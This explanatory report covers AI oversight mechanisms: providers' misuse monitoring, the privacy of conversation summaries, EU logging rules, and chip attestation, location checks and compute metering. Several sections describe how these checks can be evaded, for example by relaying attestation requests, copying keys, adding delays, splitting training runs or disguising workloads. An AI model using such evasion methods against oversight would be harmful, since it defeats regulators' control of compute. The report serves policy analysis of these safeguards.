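Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems both let the customer store the records in its own part of the cloud, encrypted with its own keys, while the provider's software searches them for patterns across time and accounts. The systems differ mainly in who is told about a problem. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that Anthropic's alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. OpenAI also alerts the customer, but it receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

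Anthropic's arrangement should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's API key or an employee is misusing the model, because the bank wants to know about it. It is less convincing if the customer itself is the culprit, because the customer, like Iran with its recordings, holds the records that could be used against it. But the provider can still screen requests as they arrive, and Anthropic does this even for customers who currently have zero retention.

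OpenAI would at least learn of the alarm, but it could not read the conversation to check whether the alarm was false. The customer can clear up a false alarm by choosing to share the text. If most alarms are false, as in the example, honest customers may have to do this often or risk losing access.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. With zero retention, he says, the customer must keep and examine the evidence instead. That seems right. These contracts are mainly about who holds the records, and a customer that chooses to hold them needs people who can investigate an alert.

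Customers also have to trust that the provider's software does only what the provider promises. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues that technical proof is better than a written policy. Tetali proposes combining encryption with remote attestation, in which a computer sends a signed statement of what software it is running. How such a system should handle appeals and software updates remains unsettled.

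People who use chatbots for personal use have fewer choices. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that zero retention has never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans, even the paid ones, and that the new system does not change this.

### Whether summaries protect privacy

Summarising conversations should protect users better than letting analysts read them, but a summary can still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found none in Clio's final summaries when they checked a run of 5,000 conversations. They relied on several imperfect protections being unlikely to fail together, and did not offer a mathematical guarantee.

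In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that Clio's summaries can reveal private information. They ran a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical conversations, and could often recover a patient's medical history from the summaries. The model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks. The researchers recommend systems with formal privacy guarantees, which set a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one person.

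Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether the attack was practical and said it was considering better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's use through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Independent auditors for the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover an attacker with the abilities and motives they had assumed, and that giving more people access makes such an attacker more likely.

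Nobody has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's live system. Still, the finding weakens the case for publishing summaries more than the case for monitoring, because searches for misuse rely mainly on restricting who sees the results, and outsiders never receive the summaries from those searches.

### The European Union's logging rules

Providers decide how to monitor most uses of their models, but the European Union's AI Act will require logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help choose job applicants, assess people's credit or identify people from a distance by their faces.

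Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace risks and check how the systems are working. For systems that identify people from a distance, the log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, compared with the usual 30 days for API records.

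These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In June the European Parliament voted to postpone them so that technical standards would be ready first, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the postponement is now in force. The new date for most stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, is 2 December 2027. Systems that are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, have until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which matters mainly for those already in use.

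A company that builds hiring software on a hosted model could have a zero-retention contract with the model's provider and still be required by EU rules to keep logs for six months, which it would have to store itself. The rules also leave out much of the misuse described above, because a general-purpose chatbot does not become a high-risk system when a criminal uses it to attack a bank.

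## How can an AI chip report where it is and what it computes?

A provider's logs are of little use if the provider is under suspicion, or if a company runs its own chips in its own building. In either case, the chips themselves could supply evidence. A government might want to know whether an exported chip is still in the country named on its licence, or how much computation went into training a model. Today's chips can help establish location, but reliably measuring training computation would need hardware that nobody has built yet.

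### What a signed message from a chip proves

Both kinds of report start with a secret key. At the factory, Nvidia fuses keys into its H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, carries a valid signature. It can then sign statements about itself, much as an IAEA camera signs its recordings. Nvidia describes this process, called attestation, as proof that a chip is genuine and running authentic firmware.

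To check a chip, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip computes short codes from its firmware and driver, then signs them along with the random number. These codes would change if anyone altered the software. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's certificate and checks that the certificate is still valid. It then compares the codes with reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements" in its account of Nvidia's system. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply.

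A valid reply shows that something holding the chip's key answered this request and reported approved software. It does not show where the chip is, who is using it or what it is computing. A computer could forward the request to a chip somewhere else and return that chip's answer. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, named this kind of relay among the problems that arise when attestation is extended from single chips to whole racks.

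Attestation also depends on keeping the key secret, even from the chip's owner. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who could read the key could load it onto a second chip, leave that one in an approved data centre to answer requests, and use the original anywhere.

### Measuring distance by response time

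GPS seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment that cost about 200 dollars. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from an American policy institute, recommends timing the chip's replies instead. A trusted server in a known place sends a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so:

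Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 6 milliseconds puts the chip within about 600 km of the server. If a radio or laser link carried the signal at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, the limit would be 900 km.

These are upper limits, because extra delay can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply proves very little about its location, since a nearby chip may also reply slowly if the traffic takes an indirect route or the chip's owner holds the reply back.

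IAPS illustrates this with a server in Osaka and real network delays. In one case, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo. In the other, the company resells the chip to a Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The last column applies the speed of light in a vacuum to the same delays.

| Where the chip is | One-way delay | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
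| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

Given the speed of signals in fibre, the chip in Tokyo replied too quickly to be in China. The reply from Shanghai is consistent with the chip being in China but doesn't prove it, so a regulator would have a reason to investigate.

Using the vacuum speed makes cheating harder, but it also makes honest owners more likely to fail the check. A limit of 1,400 km would not clear even the chip in Tokyo, because Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. IAPS expects such failures to be common, perhaps in more than half of cases. A server in Tokyo would solve the problem here, so the number and position of the servers matter a lot.

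A cheat might also rent dark fibre, which is cable that carries no one else's traffic, to avoid the detours of the public internet. This works against systems that estimate distance from typical internet delays, but it doesn't get around the physical limit on signal speed. Even through a perfectly straight cable, a signal would take 6.8 milliseconds each way between Shanghai and Osaka, and the resulting circle around Osaka, with a radius of 1,360 km, would still reach Shanghai.

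A chip's owner gains nothing by adding delay if the regulator follows the advice of O'Gara and colleagues and assumes the worst about any chip it can't clear. But a chip can also respond slowly when its owner has added no delay. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

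### Narrowing the area with several servers

Each server's measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all the circles. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented chips. They first measured delays from a machine in Sofia to 30 points around the world. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which was enough to reject nine of eleven false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

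They got much better results by measuring in the other direction, from probes in the public RIPE Atlas network. For one Nvidia B200 chip, 169 probes responded. The researchers discarded one that reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. The nearest remaining probe had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 79 km of it. Together, the probes' measurements placed the chip within 44 km of its stated data centre and ruled out all the false locations. An older V100 chip had no probe that close, and its result was less precise.

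| Measurement | Published error |
|---|---|
| Response-time methods in general (IAPS) | About 10 to 1,000 km |
| Best recent methods, with well-placed servers (IAPS) | Median below 10 km |
| Rented B200 (Alpay and Alpay) | Within 44 km of the stated site |
| Rented V100 (Alpay and Alpay) | Within 270 km of the stated site |

Alpay and Alpay's results hold for hosts that cooperate. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. In another, attackers who controlled a third of the servers shifted the apparent position by about 700 km.

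Attacks like these matter most to someone who wants to know exactly where a chip is. Checking only that it is outside a given country is easier, because one fast reply to a trustworthy server can be enough. But near a border, the reply has to be very fast. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need an answer in under one millisecond to rule Kaliningrad out.

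The method is cheap compared with sending inspectors. IAPS estimated in 2024 that several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year for the servers, plus up to a million for the firmware. They report that a basic version already works on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

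A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method would miss a chip diverted from a warehouse or on its way to the customer. Some AI developers also want to keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to check those machines.

### Estimating computation from outside the chip

Governments care about the amount of computation because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Suppose that 10,000 chips run for 30 days and that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on average:

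10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

This run would just cross the threshold. At present, regulators have to rely on the developer's own figure.

Companies that rent out chips already have much of the information they would need to check how customers use them. For billing, they record which chips each customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable now. But the records don't cover companies that use their own chips, and one provider can't see what a customer does on another provider's chips.

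Chip-hours alone do not show whether the customer was training a model or, say, simulating the climate. Workload classification is meant to tell such jobs apart by their patterns of power use, network traffic, memory traffic and processor activity. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. That figure applies to cooperative cloud customers, and nobody has systematically tested how well classification works when customers disguise their jobs, for example by mixing in irrelevant calculations.

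Even if customers are honest, most alarms could be false, as with misuse classifiers. If one job in a hundred were a large training run, a 5 per cent error rate would produce about five false alarms for every true one.

A customer can also split the work. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that found a developer could in theory present this as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. If the jobs went to different providers, each provider would see only a small part of the total. Splitting used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need far less communication. In one distributed run, INTELLECT-1, separate groups of chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

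Electricity use is harder to hide, and inspectors could use it to find a large undeclared data centre. But Ansari found no published study of how often a method based on power alone would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

### Counting operations inside the chip

A meter inside the chip would measure computation directly, so no one would have to infer it from patterns. The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic, power use and data sent to other chips. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults and improve performance, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them good enough for cooperative companies but the weakest option against anyone determined to falsify the count.

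A more trustworthy meter would sit in a protected part of the chip and sign its readings with the chip's key. O'Gara and colleagues describe several things it could count. Arithmetic operations are the most direct measure. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work, are easier to count and harder to falsify. Traffic between chips helps show whether many of them are working on one model. Counting several of these would make tampering more difficult, because the falsified readings would have to agree.

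Even if each chip's reading is correct, the total for a model can be wrong, because a developer could submit readings from 8,000 chips and leave out another 2,000. The verifier therefore also needs to know which chips were connected during training, and O'Gara and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. One approach is to encrypt the traffic between chips so that only listed chips can join the group.

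A chip that meters its work can also limit it, using a signed digital licence that covers a fixed amount of work. The chip counts down as it uses the licence up, then slows down or stops unless it has a new one. RAND researchers proposed a version in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a service, Intel On Demand, that unlocks some features of its processors in a similar way.

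The licensing authority signs each permit so that the owner can't forge one. Each permit also includes a number that rises with every new permit, which stops the owner from reusing an old one. It includes the chip's identity number too, so it can't unlock other chips. The owner may still attack the meter or the mechanism that slows the chip down.

To make that harder, the researcher James Petrie proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a necessary part of it. A block would need about 40,000 transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion:

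10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few. Thieves have long extracted secrets from bank cards by measuring tiny changes in power use, and defences against this take up extra space. Even if each block were four times as large, together they would take up only 2 per cent of the chip. The time it takes to design and manufacture a new chip seems a bigger obstacle.

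### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the monitoring in a separate processor. The design, FlexHEG, encloses an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" in one tamper-proof case. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record it, encrypt it and sign statements about it.

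Guarantee processors could let a developer prove something about a model without revealing the model. The processors on thousands of chips would combine their records into one statement, for instance that training took fewer than a certain number of operations. A rival government could check the signatures without seeing the data, the weights or the exact number of operations. The processors could also enforce rules, such as requiring a safety test during a large training run. Depending on the arrangement, the chips' owner or a group of governments could set those rules.

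If anyone tries to open the case, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys. The chip can then no longer sign anything, so it fails its next check. In a stricter version, the circuit also blows microscopic fuses and destroys the chip. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection, because a government would be unlikely to trust a rival country's device that it could not examine.

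*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers both retrofitted hardware and features built into new chips. Retrofitting matters because companies are buying huge numbers of chips that lack these features.

The sealed case has practical drawbacks. Technicians could not open it for repairs, and it would have to release a great deal of heat. Even very rare false alarms would be a problem. If each case wrongly detected tampering once in a hundred years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would have about three false alarms a day. Each false alarm would disable a chip at least until someone could restore its keys, and in the stricter version would disable it permanently.

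Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expect early versions to be less secure and support simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip, and the slowdown could decide whether anyone buys it.

### What is ready and what still needs research

Ansari's paper sorts 20 mechanisms by purpose and by how close they are to being used. The table simplifies this classification. Some mechanisms appear twice because a basic version is closer to being used than a secure one.

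| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Provider records; workload classification with cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; reporting rules |
| Near term | Location by response time; chip registry; customer identity checks; classification that resists disguise | Attestation with existing commercial features | Limits on cluster size set outside the chip; wider controls on chip manufacturing |
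| Needs research | Operation meters in the chip | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG | Off-switches; remote disabling; expiring licences in hardware |
| Speculative | None | Approval of training runs by several governments | Networking limits built into the chip |

Proof of training is a way to check how a developer made a model. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, and an inspector reruns a few stretches of training to see whether each one leads from one saved copy to the next.

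The mechanisms that a treaty between rival states would most need are mostly the least developed. Ansari puts six at the core of such a treaty, and four of them need research: operation meters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches. Physical inspection and some controls on chip manufacturing are usable now. This makes sense because the mechanisms that work today mostly depend on a company that keeps honest records or a government that can punish it for false ones, and a rival state can't count on either.

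Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The total would be five and a half to eight years. Ansari worries that this may be too slow. Governments can require new features fairly easily while only a few companies make advanced chips, but in Ansari's rough scenarios that advantage fades sometime between 2032 and 2036.

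The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so chip companies may be further ahead than the ratings indicate. At least one limitation in the paper is already out of date. The paper describes Nvidia's confidential computing, the protected mode on which much of this attestation relies, as unable to cover several chips at once. Nvidia says the mode now extends across its full Vera Rubin rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts the links between all 72 AI chips. Even so, a training run on 10,000 chips would need compatible reports from about 140 such racks.

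### Making tampering detectable

No chip is likely to withstand a government laboratory that can take it apart. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, and that the right protection depends on who is attacking.

A company that wants to avoid reporting rules would probably look for software weaknesses, and signed firmware can stop most such attacks. A well-funded criminal group might measure the chip's power use to extract a key, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. For both kinds of attacker, Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost more than complying. A state could go further and cut into the chip with a focused ion beam, but it would have to repeat this slow work on every chip. Ansari therefore sees a greater danger in a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect the whole production run.

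Ansari proposes tamper-evidence as the standard for defending against a state, meaning that an attack should leave signs that someone can find later, as it does with an IAEA seal.

This is a more realistic goal than a chip that nobody can break into, but somebody has to examine the chips, and owners can plausibly claim that missing ones failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent a year needed replacing. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would discard around 450 a year. An owner could take some chips apart, extract their keys and report the chips as broken. Inspectors would need to collect the failed chips, or at least cancel their keys.

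### Recognising a chip without a stored key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) try to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and a copied key works as well as the original. An owner cannot simply copy the manufacturing differences to another chip.

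Their program makes the chip's many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which they do so varies slightly from chip to chip, and over many rounds it forms a recognisable pattern. A single pattern would be no safer than a key, because the owner could save it and send it again, so the program takes a starting number, or seed, that changes the race. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its patterns for many secret seeds. A server could later send the chip one of those seeds and check both the pattern and the response time. Each seed would be used only once.

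Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips with two seeds, running the program ten times for each. They used eight runs to register a chip and the other two to identify it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match from two runs gave 100 per cent, although with a sample this small the true figure could be as low as 98.5 per cent.

Alpay and Alpay also propose a fingerprint, based on how quickly different parts of a chip reach its memory, and say it solves the relay problem. Their test is less convincing on this point because they compared chips of different models, which are easier to tell apart. Tee and Happel tested chips that were all the same model, as they would be in a real data centre.

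Results from 24 chips may not hold for the millions in use. Nobody knows whether the patterns stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or is moved to another country. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones could still face a new one.

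Timing is a more immediate problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the location check depends on differences of a few milliseconds. An owner who ran the program 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds. That could cover the extra round-trip time to a chip 2,900 km farther away, so the reply would still reach the server when expected.

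## Is chip tracking being adopted, and does it work?

Location checks are reaching commercial use well before meters that count a chip's operations. Nvidia plans to make some overseas customers show where their chips are, and the US Congress is considering a bill that would require some means of checking on every advanced AI chip sold abroad.

Both are meant to stop smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers still got more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. A chip may pass from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller before anyone uses it, and each sale gives smugglers a chance to divert it.

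### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered high-performance AI chips already under export controls. Each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, such as software that authenticates the chip or regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

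The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. But this applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only with techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment.

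Response-time checks are one of several ways to comply with the rule, and periodic on-site audits would also count. The rule applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so as worded, a chip already in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism until it was re-exported or transferred.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide evidence or borrow chips to replace missing ones. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this. The Commerce Department could presumably ask for such visits, but the quoted text does not require it to.

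Under one clause of the bill, nobody may read the law as requiring a mechanism that could "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which restricts where it will work. The government therefore could not use this law to demand a kill switch, but a chip company could still choose to build one. Some supporters go further and claim that the bill bans dangerous features. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes the clause but describes back doors, kill switches and spyware as explicitly forbidden.

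Supporters hope to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The act was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering adding. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. His support improved the act's chances, but the act was not yet law.

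### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, before any law required chip tracking, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. The data can also indicate which country a chip is in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines server readings with communication delays.

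On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips to other businesses, outside the United States. It had already made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The software is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, so customers have no reason to refuse it over price.

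Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It has not said how many chips it has sold in total, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of them the software covers. By the measure Tavenner uses for smuggled chips, 100,000 would make up less than half of one leading supercomputer. Many of the customers who installed the software before Nvidia required it were probably those with the least to hide.

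The customer receives the location data first. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists what the company left out of its announcement:

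- when neoclouds must start using the software
- which chips the requirement covers
- what happens to a company that refuses
- whether BIS will receive data outside audits

The third omission may matter most. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that rejects the software, but the company will still have the chips it already bought.

Older chips are another gap. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out earlier generations such as the H100.

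A neocloud could also keep every chip where it belongs and rent them all to a Chinese company over the internet, which location data would not reveal. New Commerce Department rules on remote access address this problem separately, and Nvidia said it would apply them worldwide. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

### Which tracking methods CSET recommends

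In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It assesses each method of checking a chip's location on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and response-time checks currently meet all four criteria. The others are not secure enough, and some are also not verifiable or accurate enough. For example, Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to fake the pictures.

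CSET compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than response-time checks. CSET also expects response-time checks to scale better to larger numbers of chips. It describes their cost as feasible but "non-trivial", which fits Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of several million dollars a year.

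CSET still wants inspectors to follow up suspicious results. An invented example shows why. Suppose that smugglers have taken the chips from 10 of 500 foreign data centres, and that BIS can afford to visit 50. Response-time checks flag 60 data centres, including eight of the ten that have lost their chips. The average number of those ten that inspectors would find is:

Visits chosen at random = 50 × (10 ÷ 500) = 1

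Visits chosen from the flagged sites = 50 × (8 ÷ 60) ≈ 6.7

The checks make the visits nearly seven times as productive, but without the visits BIS would have no good way to tell which 52 of the 60 suspects are honest.

Response-time checks can show BIS where a chip is, but BIS also needs to know where the chip should be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body keep track of every chip's intended location, even if the chip changes hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CNAS (2025) recommends that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip, which would help to supply this information.

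CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers that send the challenges and collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Otherwise, chip companies would be looking for evidence against their own customers, or customers against themselves. Fleet Intelligence has this weakness because customers check their own chips with the seller's software.

CSET proposes that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. This seems sensible because there is so little practical experience with the technology, although for now companies would have only two methods to choose from.

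### The shortcomings CSET thinks people neglect

CSET concludes that location checks would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it also finds that "significant shortcomings" reduce their value, and argues that these have received too little attention in the debate.

Chip tracking has limited accuracy. Voltgrid News, citing a report in Tech Times, says CSET estimates it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A server could place a chip that precisely only if the reply came back within about a third of a millisecond. This estimate is less optimistic than the best results IAPS cites, but that accuracy would still be enough to show that a chip in Malaysia was not in China. It would not reliably distinguish two data centres in the same city, or Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. A smuggler could therefore move chips from an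 approved company to a front company nearby, and the chips might still pass the location check.

The checks also cannot show who is using a chip. According to the same report, attackers with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location, perhaps with a relay or a copied key.

Response-time checks miss chips in transit. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* reports that American authorities have hidden trackers in selected shipments that they suspected were going to China. These trackers can help prosecutors build a case, but they follow only shipments that investigators already suspect.

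### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia was more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises an interview in which Foster recalled the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

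Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself, because a cosponsor has an interest in the answer. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require location software for a class of customers. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also cites demonstrations of response-time checks on H100 chips. The House committee's text calls only for feasible techniques and would allow audits, which need no new technology. It is therefore hard to argue that companies could not comply.

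It is fairer to criticize the software as untested. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 chips covers machines whose owners wanted or accepted the software, so it is not evidence of how well the software works when an owner tries to falsify what it reports.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible on a large scale. It adds that chips sit inside servers, often within complicated systems run by several companies, and that a chip's location means little without that context. The point about context is a good one, and it is why CSET wants a record of each chip's intended location. The feasibility objection matters less, because the bill does not require continuous tracking. Even its strictest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online.

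A chip engineer interviewed for Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly check whether their neighbours are still present. The owner would learn that the systems were still together, but not exactly where they were, and a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This would help more against someone who removes a few chips from a large installation than against a reseller who ships a complete installation to China.

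### Back doors and lost sales

Nvidia says publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the company is concerned tracking would damage overseas customers' trust. Customers who fear American control over the chips they buy might choose a supplier from another country.

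China's government also opposes location tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The summons suggests that tracking proposals in Washington put chip sales at risk, because they can give Beijing a reason to discourage purchases that American law allows.

Supporters reply that a response-time check reveals very little. According to Transformer, it shows roughly how far the chip could be from the server, but not the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. The check also does not need a way to switch the chip off. These answers are convincing for a simple response-time check, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which also gathers information about how the chips are performing.

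Even so, a foreign customer has to trust that the chip's firmware does only what Nvidia says. The wording of an American bill cannot prove that, and a later law could require more. Independent examination of the firmware would give better assurance. Petrie and colleagues similarly want their guarantee processor to be open to inspection.

The number of sales that chip companies would lose by tracking their chips is unknown. If a rule required tracking from all American chip companies, customers could not avoid it by switching between them, but they could still buy from Chinese suppliers. Nuclear vendors are in a better position because making a reactor easy to inspect can help them sell it.

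### No evidence yet that tracking reduces smuggling

The evidence on location checks so far is about whether companies can deploy them. There is no public evidence that they have reduced smuggling. When Reuters asked, Nvidia would not say whether its Fleet Intelligence software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Neither Nvidia nor BIS appears to have announced a case in which the software exposed a diverted chip.

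CSET's 10 million simulations compare how two methods would perform under assumed conditions. They do not measure how real smugglers have responded, so they do not fill this gap. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some smuggling but calls the amount "unknowable".

Supporters can reasonably reply that nobody should expect such evidence until the checks are widely used. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check gives early warning. That is a good reason to try the checks, especially if the cost stays in the millions. A single prosecution that broke up a large smuggling ring might justify the expense.

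Measuring the effect will be difficult because nobody knows how much smuggling there is. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether the hidden part is 50 per cent of the total or 90 per cent. Suppose the known schemes involved 50,000 chips:

If half is hidden, total = 50,000 ÷ 0.5 = 100,000

If nine-tenths is hidden, total = 50,000 ÷ 0.1 = 500,000

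With this much uncertainty, a one-third drop in smuggling could easily go undetected. Counting the cases BIS discovers would not reliably show whether smuggling had changed either, because a rise could mean that there was more smuggling or that BIS had become better at finding it.

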